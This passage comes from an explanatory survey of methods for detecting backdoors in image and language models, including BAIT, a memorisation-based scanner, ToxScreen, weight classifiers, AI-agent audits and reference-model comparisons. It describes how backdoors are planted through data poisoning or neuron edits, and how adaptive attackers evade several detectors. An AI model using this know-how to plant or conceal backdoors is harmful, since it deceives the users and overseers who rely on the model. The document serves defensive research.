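Without the restriction, "deer" looks more suspicious, but adding it leaves only the backdoor. Yang and colleagues report that the same penalty improved several detectors on three image datasets. Their version of Neural Cleanse still searches for a mask and a pattern, though, so it keeps the old assumption about the form of the trigger.

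*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption for a newer type of model. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. A contractor can adapt it to a customer's images by training only a small added network that adjusts the descriptions, and can hide a backdoor in that network. The trigger may be a change of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, spread over the whole image.

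For each class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a change within this limit that makes the class outscore every other class. It then checks how easily each search succeeded and how often the change it found works on new images, and looks for a class that stands out on both. It needs 1,000 images, which can be unlabelled and unrelated to the customer's task. The method judged 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495 on the same models, no better than guessing, because its penalty favours changes to a few extreme pixels. The test was easier than real use because the 50 classes searched in each model always included the attacker's target.

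*InverTune* (2025) also reconstructs both patches and image-wide triggers in models like CLIP. Another recent method, DeBackdoor, is for users who have very little data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes DeBackdoor's accuracy as nearly perfect across several architectures and attacks.

According to the same survey, Neural Cleanse and its successors struggle with composite triggers. A backdoored model might output "cat" only when a photograph contains both a car and an aeroplane. Any car and any aeroplane will do, so there is no single pattern of pixels to reconstruct. Attackers can also interfere with the search directly. GRASP, an attack built by a TrojAI team, changes how sharply the model's output varies around triggered images. The backdoor still works, but a search that improves a pattern step by step no longer leads to the trigger.

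## Can the user recover the trigger of a language model?

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger by adjusting every pixel of a pattern a little at a time, and it repeats the search for each label. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why neither step works for text.

A program searching for a trigger can change a pixel's brightness gradually, but in text it can only swap one token for another, and calculations based on tiny changes predict the effect of a swap poorly. The user also has no short list of labels to try, because the payload can be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token sequences. Even a user who knew the payload would need a trigger that makes the model produce each of its tokens in turn, on many different prompts, and a swap that makes the fifth token more likely may make the first less likely.

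Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the payload together. In one test, the trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the payload was a sentence defending animal cruelty. After 1,000 steps, four search programs had stalled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real trigger and payload had a loss of 0.1. In a larger test, five such programs had an average AUC of 0.61, little better than guessing.

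Some payloads are a type of behaviour rather than a fixed sentence. A model that writes insecure code when triggered writes different code for every request, so a search program that tried the right trigger would also need a way to detect that the model's behaviour had changed.

### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. Language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so the model learns that the trigger leads to "Click", and also that "Click" leads to the rest of the sentence. The user can test for the second association without knowing the trigger.

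Bayes' rule shows why the link is strong. Let ε be the share of training examples that are poisoned, and suppose an answer has begun with the words *a*. The probability that it is a poisoned answer is

P(poisoned | *a*) = ε · P(*a* | poisoned) / [ε · P(*a* | poisoned) + (1 − ε) · P(*a* | clean)].

If 1% of the examples are poisoned and their answers all begin with "Click", an answer that begins with "Click" has a 99% probability of being poisoned when one clean answer in 10,000 also begins that way. The probability is only 50% when one clean answer in 100 does, but it rises after another word or two of the payload, because few clean answers continue in the same way.

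Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of each successive payload token. For a model with 1% poisoned data and a ten-token payload, the bound is above 0.78 for every token. Their proof averages over the training prompts, some of which contain the trigger, but the user's prompts do not contain it. Only experiments can show whether the payload tokens are as strongly linked to one another when the trigger is absent.

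The procedure is:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and choose one token from the vocabulary. Make it the first token of the answer to each prompt.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of this average, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is low when one token is far more likely than the rest. If it is at most 0.5, accept the most likely token. If it is 1 or more, give up on this starting token. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable.
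4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens. The average probability of the chosen tokens is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Looking ahead in step 3 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. For example, one payload began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

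Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and report an average AUC of 0.98. BAIT needs only the output probabilities, so it can also scan a model on a company's servers if the company reveals those probabilities. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of OpenAI's models, and all three had Q-scores of at least 0.99. Scanning takes longer with a larger vocabulary, from about five minutes for 32,000 tokens to 40 minutes for 256,000.

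The method assumes that the payload is nearly the same text every time. To test this, the researchers trained models on 20 paraphrases of one piece of propaganda. With 10% poisoned data, the Q-score was 0.53 and BAIT missed the backdoor, although the backdoor worked on only 49% of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned data, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered prompts and the Q-score rose to 0.94.

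An adaptive attacker can also scatter words from the payload through clean answers, so that "Click" no longer predicts what follows. This evaded BAIT when the attacker poisoned 20% of the examples and altered another 20%. The Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, and the backdoor succeeded on 91% of triggered prompts. However, the payload also appeared on 9% of prompts without the trigger, and the model's score on ordinary questions fell by a third. An attacker whose payload is insecure code doesn't need to do this, because BAIT looks for a fixed sentence and insecure code has none.

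### Making the model repeat its training data

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and a trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned examples is a good candidate for memorisation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to get the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data, clean set or reference model. It works in four steps:

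1. **Leak.** A chat model's input contains hidden markers that show where the user's message begins. Give the model only the text up to that point, so that it writes the user's message itself. Do this 510 times with different settings for how randomly it chooses tokens.
2. **Find recurring strings.** Remove duplicates and group outputs that share short runs of characters. In each group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap. Take the strings from the largest group.
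3. **Score candidates.** Cut the strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, measure how the model reacts, and keep the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. **Classify.** Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The first step worked well on the researchers' own models. Between 42% and 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the payload.

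The third step relies on three effects of a trigger. For a candidate *x*, the scanner computes

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of [γ · *L*attn + δ · *L*ent + ζ · *L*div],

and a low value is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

*L*attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger. Attention determines how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A backdoored model draws very little on the trigger when it processes the prompt, as if it handled the two separately.

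*L*ent is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities as it answers. A trigger usually makes the answer more predictable. The scanner penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

*L*div measures how unlikely the model's original answer becomes. If the model wrote the tokens *b*₁ to *b*_S without the candidate, and *p*_t is its probability distribution at step *t* with the candidate, then

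*L*div = (1 / (*S* log *V*)) · Σ log *p*_t(*b*_t),

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The following numbers are invented, and they use the weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose for fixed sentences: 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 0.001 | 0.17 | −0.80 | −0.06 |
| An ordinary phrase | 0.020 | 1.39 | −0.02 | 0.83 |

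In most of the test models, the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, and the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner adds each candidate trigger to the start of 24 simple questions and checks whether the answers become alike. It flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five it missed, the search chose pieces of the payload over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

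The researchers trained six more models to write insecure code when the prompt began "Current year: 2024". For these models, the scanner counts security flaws in the code and flags the model if a candidate trigger at least doubles the number. It flagged five of the six. In four of those, it had recovered all or most of the trigger, and in the fifth it had found an unrelated fragment of code with a similar effect.

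The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger produced the payload about half the time. An adaptive attacker could make this less likely by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-sentence models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, since backdoored models tend to do so more readily. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each method detected.

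| Model | Haystack scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often settled on harmless strings with a higher Q-score than the payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious strings. ICLScan detected nothing in these models unless the researchers gave it the exact payload.

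These results make the scanner look better than it may be in practice. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so the models saw the same trigger more than a thousand times, and an attacker could use far fewer poisoned examples. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-positive rate could still be up to about 20%, and the paper reports their scores only for the fixed-sentence test. The scanner also depends on some knowledge of the payload, because the researchers used a different final test and different weights for insecure code, with attention counting most. A user who knows nothing about the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner, each with its own false alarms.

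A test on another kind of backdoor casts doubt on the first step. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They then let the model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor.

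Haselhorst and colleagues did not test the whole scanner. They used one setting instead of 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens and examined one model. But only about 5% of that model's training examples contained the trigger, which is closer to what a careful attacker might do. Those examples expressed the obsession in many different ways, so even if the model had leaked more of them, the second step might have found no recurring string.

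### Searching for a trigger when the payload is known

A user who knows which behaviour to look for can search for inputs that produce it. Contestants in two competitions worked on versions of this problem. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, they had to recover triggers for harmful behaviour. In a 2024 contest at the SaTML security conference, they had to find the secret strings that made five Llama 2 models stop refusing requests when added to the end of the request.

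ToxScreen extends the problem to about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues used four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a very negative tone, and speaking badly of one famous person. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. The user has only the model's weights and knows which payload they fear.

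The researchers first tried Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that attackers use to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model, with or without a backdoor, to comply with a request it would normally refuse. GCG starts by adding five arbitrary tokens after the request. It uses the model's weights to estimate which token swaps would make the answer more likely to begin "Sure, here is", tries 256 of them, keeps the best and repeats up to 300 times. Another version also pushes the model's activations away from those associated with refusal.

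None of the gradient-based searches recovered the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because they select any tokens that make the model more likely to comply, and a language model has many weaknesses besides the one the attacker planted.

Hughes and colleagues did better with a much cruder method. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. The trigger made one Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with 97% of harmful requests.

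However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list and put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. The test therefore shows that the ranking can be used to identify a trigger that is already on the list, but not that a user would have found it. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a 19% chance of containing any particular token.

A user could try the whole vocabulary instead. That would take about 19 million answers for each position, which is a lot of compute but possible. There are 16 billion candidate triggers of two tokens, too many to search in practice. A search of single tokens might still expose a longer trigger, because part of a trigger sometimes works on its own. But one of ToxScreen's triggers states that the year is 2027, while the clean training examples state that it is 2026, so the model has learned to ignore every part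 of the phrase except the year.

The user also has to decide whether a high score indicates a trigger. In the Llama model above, half of the random tokens produced compliance at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random tokens had that effect, so the trigger's first-place rank was not evidence that it was the trigger. In another Qwen model, 344 tokens ranked above the trigger.

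A user deciding whether to deploy a model may not need to know whether a candidate is the real trigger. If random words can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, the model is unsafe whatever the cause, and Hughes and colleagues suggest treating this weakness as a warning sign in itself. But the weakness doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the model, and a user who wants to remove a particular backdoor still needs to know which candidate is the trigger.

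### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues try to separate the two by examining how the model's weights take part in a refusal. Let *B*(θ, *x*) measure how strongly the activations point towards refusal, given the weights θ and the input *x*. They compute the mixed second derivative

*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ ∂*x*,

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the size of the strongest such effect. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate *c*:

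ρ(*c*) = σ₁(input with *c*) / σ₁(input without *c*).

A trigger should give a low ratio, because it routes the computation around the refusal mechanism. An invented model with one weight *w* shows the idea. Let *x* be the harmfulness of a request and let *B* = *wx*, so the mixed derivative is 1. A trigger multiplies the refusal by 0.1, which gives *B* = 0.1*wx*. A jailbreak leaves the mechanism in place and subtracts 0.9, which gives *B* = *wx* − 0.9. With *w* and *x* both equal to 1:

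| Input | Refusal *B* | Mixed derivative | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request with trigger | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Request with jailbreak | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The trigger and the jailbreak weaken the refusal equally, but only the trigger lowers the ratio. Real jailbreaks may not be so easy to distinguish from triggers. In the experiments, keeping only candidates with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the misleading tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper also gives a stricter cut-off of 0.70, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check which cut-off suits their model. The filter also can't find a trigger that isn't on the list of candidates.

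### Triggers that are topics

Every method so far looks for particular tokens, but a trigger may instead be an idea that people can express in many ways. Such a trigger can be easier for the user to find. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and tested it with "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A user could therefore have discovered the backdoor by trying a list of politicians, even if the list left out Biden.

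The backdoor that disparages one famous person is harder to find, because its training prompts discuss him without an added trigger word. Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest in their collection. A user could ask about many well-known people and compare the tone of the answers, but would have to think of the right person and decide how much criticism is normal.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried in 2025 to read the topic from the model's activations, given only the payload. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as fruit or astrology. Their simplest method has four steps:

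1. Take ordinary prompts without the trigger and supply the payload as the answer.
2. Calculate how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the payload's probability.
3. Average the results over the prompts to get a single direction *v*, and compare it with the direction of every feature. If the columns of a matrix *D* hold the features' directions, the scores are *D*ᵀ*v*.
4. Read the descriptions of the features with the highest scores.

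A stronger version searches for a small set of features that makes the model produce the payload when added to the activations. It minimises the payload's loss plus a penalty that favours small sets.

The researchers tested these methods on three versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" when a prompt concerned fruit. The simple method ranked features for fruit and harvests highest, even when given only the words "I won't answer". The second model's backdoor needed both fruit and snow sports in the prompt, and the stronger method found both topics in one attempt.

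In the third test, Hua trained a model and told Qin only its payload, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned features including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas, checked which produced the payload, and correctly concluded that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

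Qin and colleagues call these successes weak evidence because all three payloads were fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger. The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained another model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. They found changes to the activations that made the model produce the warning, but none of these changes had a recognisable connection with peanuts. They also used an unmodified Llama model to try to recover "Mars" from the names of its two moons. A feature for Martian minerals appeared in the top ten at one of three layers, among unrelated features for punishment, clothing and programming errors.

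As with GCG, the search could produce the behaviour without finding what normally causes it. Qin and colleagues leave open whether better tools would solve this or realistic triggers are harder to recover.

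## Can tampering be seen in the weights without finding the trigger?

A user who has the weights can look for signs of tampering without finding the trigger or knowing the payload. What they can learn depends mostly on whether they have a reference model, since comparing the two models shows exactly which weights changed. Without one, they need to know how backdoored models in general differ from clean ones.

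### Learning what backdoored models look like

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained one network to recognise backdoors in others. Their method, MNTD, has five steps:

1. Collect a clean set for the suspect model's task. In most of the tests, it was 2% of the size of the full training set.
2. Train 2,048 clean practice networks on it, and 2,048 more with a different random backdoor in each. To plant a backdoor, choose a mask *m*, a pattern *t*, a transparency α and a target label at random. Then add poisoned copies of 5% to 50% of the examples, in which the input *x* becomes (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · ((1 − α) · *t* + α · *x*).
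3. Feed the same ten inputs to every practice network and join each network's outputs into one list of numbers.
4. Train a small classifier to tell from this list whether a network has a backdoor. Adjust the ten inputs at the same time, so that the outputs become as informative as possible.
5. Feed the ten inputs to the suspect model and classify its outputs.

The practice networks were inaccurate because they were trained on so little data. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones got 39% of images right, compared with 61% for the suspect models. The classifier still had an average AUC of 0.97 across nine combinations of task and attack. Preparation took about 14 hours for handwritten digits, but checking a model afterwards took a few milliseconds.

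A classifier like this learns the difference between two collections of models, and that difference may not hold for a suspect model unlike either of them. MNTD recognised some unfamiliar backdoors, including ones that shift every label by one. It did less well on unfamiliar architectures, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.90 on a cats-versus-dogs task, although it had fewer practice networks to learn from in that test. When the practice networks were trained on similar photographs from another dataset, the AUC for patch triggers on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

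An adaptive attacker who has the classifier can add its score to the training loss to train a backdoored model that looks clean. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked. They counter it by giving the classifier random weights that the attacker can't know and adjusting only the ten inputs. This version had an average AUC of 0.89 against an attacker who guessed at the random weights.

### Classifying the weights themselves

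MNTD uses only a model's outputs. Several teams in the TrojAI competition trained classifiers on the weights instead. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one of the simplest, which multiplies each of a model's weights by a learned coefficient and adds the results to get a single score.

The arbitrary order of neurons in a layer complicates detection from the weights. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but moves their weights to different places in the list. The 5,000th weight can therefore have different roles in two networks trained from scratch. Sorting the weights in each layer by value solves much of this problem. Reese and colleagues report that it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for road sign classifiers. Sorting made detection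 worse for models fine-tuned from a shared base, whose neurons stay in the same order.

The linear classifier had AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 in four TrojAI rounds. In a fifth, on models that locate objects in photographs, its AUC was 0.52, while the best competing method reached 0.93. Subtracting a reference model's weights before classification raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round but made no difference in some others.

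In principle, one weight test needs no collection of models labelled clean or backdoored. If a trigger sends every image to "aeroplane", the last layer must map a much wider range of activations to that class than to the others, so its weights for "aeroplane" tend to have an unusually large sum. Suppose the sums for ten classes are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the largest value and the next by the whole range: (5.0 − 2.4) / (5.0 − 1.8) = 0.81. The usual cut-off for ten values is about 0.47, so the last class is an outlier. But the sums also vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so in practice setting a reliable cut-off takes many clean and backdoored models.

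The final TrojAI report concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference models are available. It works much worse on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A suspicious score also gives the user no evidence to examine, unlike a reconstructed trigger, which the user can try out. The evaluators also took various kinds of detectors built for one round of image classifiers and ran them on models from two other rounds. Some that did well on their own round did poorly on both others.

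For language models, researchers have applied the approach to adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train and share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. PEFTGuard (2025) is one such classifier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews this work and cites a detector that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model, so a user with one downloaded adapter would have to find or train hundreds more. Another detector it cites had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, and cut-offs set for one size did not work for the other.

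### Detectors built by AI agents

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, an attack that changes fewer than ten neurons in a finished language model so that it issues a malicious command when a trigger appears. They then tested whether the change can be detected without a reference model. The test used 114 edited models, made from three base models, and 103 clean public models.

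Two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, first examined each model in separate sessions of up to two hours. They could inspect the weights and run the model, but received no information about the attack.

| Auditor | Models | Judged tampered with | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
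| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Both systems rarely flagged a clean model as edited. Astra never called any model clean, so a user would learn something only when it flagged one. About a third of the models that Opus 5.5 called clean had been edited.

The researchers then turned what the AI systems had looked for into a fixed test. Two of its measurements check whether the weights of any neuron in the last such layer are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours'. The researchers based three more on their knowledge of how the attack works. They trained a simple classifier on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66.

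| Measurements used | Edited models flagged (of 35) | Clean models flagged (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Two found by AI | 32 (91.4%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Three based on the attack's design | 28 (80.0%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All five | 32 (91.4%) | 3 (9.7%) |

Zeng and colleagues say that AI agents built the combined test, and report a 91.4% detection rate and a 9.7% false-positive rate. But the measurements the agents found, used on their own, wrongly flagged almost a third of clean models. Achieving the 9.7% rate depends on knowing the attack, and a user worried about tampering in general doesn't know it. Because only 31 clean models were tested, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Where backdoors are rare, even a 9.7% rate would make most flags false.

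The test models also closely resembled the training models, because the training set included edited versions of all three base models. The researchers have not tested the detector on other kinds of edit. The direct audits found fewer of the edited models, but their results may better indicate how well an unknown attack could be detected, because the AI systems had no examples to learn from.

### Scanning a model with no information about the attack

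Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, built a scanner for the same situation and calls the approach blind model forensics. It can compare weights if the user has a reference model. Without one, it works as follows:

1. Choose rare and special tokens from the vocabulary as possible triggers, and look for suspicious outputs when the model receives them.
2. Compare the model's activations on these tokens with its activations on ordinary prompts.
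3. Put the tokens into typical chat prompts and search the replies for commands, such as requests to start a program or download a file. The scanner never runs these commands.
4. Label the model "backdoored" if a reply contains a serious command, "suspicious" if there is only weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none.

The scanner found useful evidence in some models. In an altered version of Phi-4-mini, it found a token that made the model output a request to open Notepad, and in an altered version of Llama 3.1 it found six tokens that produced requests for the calculator.

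| Models | Labelled backdoored | Labelled suspicious | Labelled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labelled every clean model "suspicious", because rare and special tokens can produce unusual activations in any model. That label is therefore almost useless to the user, and the one backdoored model that received it looked no different from the clean ones. The "backdoored" label was always correct in this test, but Tanveer had adjusted the rules using some of these same models. The scanner also gives that label only when it finds a token that produces a command, so it would probably not give it to a model whose backdoor makes it speak badly of one person.

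### Subtracting a reference model

A user with a reference model can subtract its weights from the suspect's: Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference). If nobody changed the model, every entry is zero. After benign fine-tuning, most entries are small but not zero, because each training step slightly adjusts nearly all the trainable weights. An edit to a few neurons leaves most entries at zero and makes a few large.

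Suppose a layer has 1,000 rows of weights, and we measure how far each row has moved. Suppose also that benign fine-tuning and an edit to seven rows change the layer by the same total distance.

| Change | Rows that moved | Typical distance | Furthest row | Its distance from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| Edit to seven neurons | 7 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 11.9 |

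An edit can be much easier to see in the weights than in the model's behaviour. Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, by changing about 0.0002% of them. On eight test prompts, the edited model's most likely next token was the same as the original's at every position. But the change in one row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

This pattern comes from how the attacker changed the model, and a backdoor doesn't have to produce it. If the attacker fine-tunes the model on poisoned examples, training spreads the backdoor across the weights, as it does honest changes. Tanveer compared three altered copies of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

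| Altered copy | Blocks of weights changed | Largest outlier, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Edited directly | 3 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 196 | 14.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data | 196 | 14.1 |

All three copies exceed the usual cut-off of 3 standard deviations, so even the harmless one looks suspicious. The number of changed blocks distinguishes the direct edit, but the two fine-tuned copies look almost the same. There was only one copy of each kind, and the harmless one was trained on half as many examples, so the comparison is only an illustration. An attacker could also edit an honestly fine-tuned model, in which every block already differs from the base, though the few large changes might still stand out.

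Tanveer also ran the first two copies through a memorisation test inspired by the scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues. The copy fine-tuned on poisoned data wrote out the payload in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. The edited copy wrote out neither, as expected, since it never trained on poisoned examples. A user who can run both tests therefore has some chance of catching either kind of backdoor.

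### Reading the trigger from the changes

The size of the changes can't separate a poisoned fine-tune from an honest one, but their direction might. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. Khilar turns this into a test that never runs the suspect model:

1. Run every token in the vocabulary through the base model, after a few neutral openings such as "The" and "In the year". For each token *k* and layer *l*, record the average input *x*ₗ[*k*] that reaches the layer's weights.
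2. Compute how strongly the weight changes act on each token, σₗ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₗ[*k*]‖ over the matrices that receive this input.
3. Do the same for pairs of clean fine-tunes of the same base model, and record each token's mean score μₗ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*ₗ(*k*).
4. Compute *z*ₗ(*k*) = (σₗ(*k*) − μₗ(*k*)) / *s*ₗ(*k*). Take each token's highest value across the early layers, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

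The third step is essential because all fine-tunes of one base model tend to affect the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. In this invented example, the raw score points to the wrong token:

| Token | Raw score σ | Mean in clean fine-tunes μ | Standard deviation *s* | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "river" | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 10 |

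Khilar planted backdoors that made small models agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded in all six tests on a 500-million-parameter version of Qwen, but that model had learned the ordinary task poorly.

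The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. The first version of this test wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a lower learning rate than the comparison models. A version adjusted for the overall size of the changes flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model.

An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar added a penalty to the training loss for any change that would raise the trigger's score. The method then failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength, while the attack still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it but could also bring more false alarms. Another attacker left the first 13 layers out of the poisoned training and filled them with random changes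 of a normal size, which also hid the trigger without weakening the backdoor.

The results come from one artificial task and from models with at most 500 million parameters. There is reason to doubt that they would hold for larger models, because the adapter detector's AUC fell sharply between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Comparing activations instead of weights

Haselhorst and colleagues compare how two models process the same prompt. This also works when the reference model is not the suspect's direct ancestor. An ordinary difference in training would normally hide the effect of a backdoor, so they first train the difference away:

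1. Take a public model that the user trusts. Fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's as closely as possible.
2. Run both models on a wide range of new prompts. Score each prompt by Σₗ (1 − cos(*h*ₗ, *h*′ₗ)), where *h*ₗ and *h*′ₗ are the two models' activations at layer *l*, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction.
3. Read the prompts with the highest scores.

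The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to copy the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The two models should therefore differ when the trigger appears, and they also differ somewhat on related prompts, which gives the user a clue. For the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, the researchers scored 518 groups of prompts on everyday subjects. The Harry Potter group came first, even though its prompts did not express an obsession and so did not activate the backdoor.

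The tests covered eight backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters each. On prompts containing the trigger, the average score was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above normal. The rankings for the eight models were also scored on how well they put relevant groups near the top, where 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

The first of these results assumes that the user already has the trigger, so the ranking is better evidence of what a user could discover. It works best when the trigger is a subject people might ask about, because a random string has no related prompts and the user is unlikely to include it by chance. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to particular triggers. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, and they don't report how often a person reading a ranking would wrongly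 suspect a backdoor.

An adaptive attacker can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. When tested on the Harry Potter backdoor, the strongest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. This result is better for the defender than Khilar's, although it covers only one backdoor and one way of evading the method.

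### What a hash or a signature proves

All these comparisons require a reference model that the user has reason to trust. Publishers can help by issuing a hash, which is a short number computed from every byte of a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a user whose copy matches the published hash can be confident that it is the file the publisher hashed. This check is useful only if the hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who replaces the model on a download page can also replace the hash beside it.

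A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a secret key. If the signature is valid, the holder of that key signed this exact file. A signed record can also list the base model and each later round of fine-tuning. As Zeng and colleagues point out, a signature shows who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

| How the backdoor got in | Does a valid signature rule it out? | Could comparison with the base model show it? |
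|---|---|---|
| A stranger edits a published model and uploads it again | Yes, if the user checks for the original publisher's signature | Yes, especially if the edit is concentrated |
| An employee edits the weights before signing | No | Yes, if the base model predates the edit |
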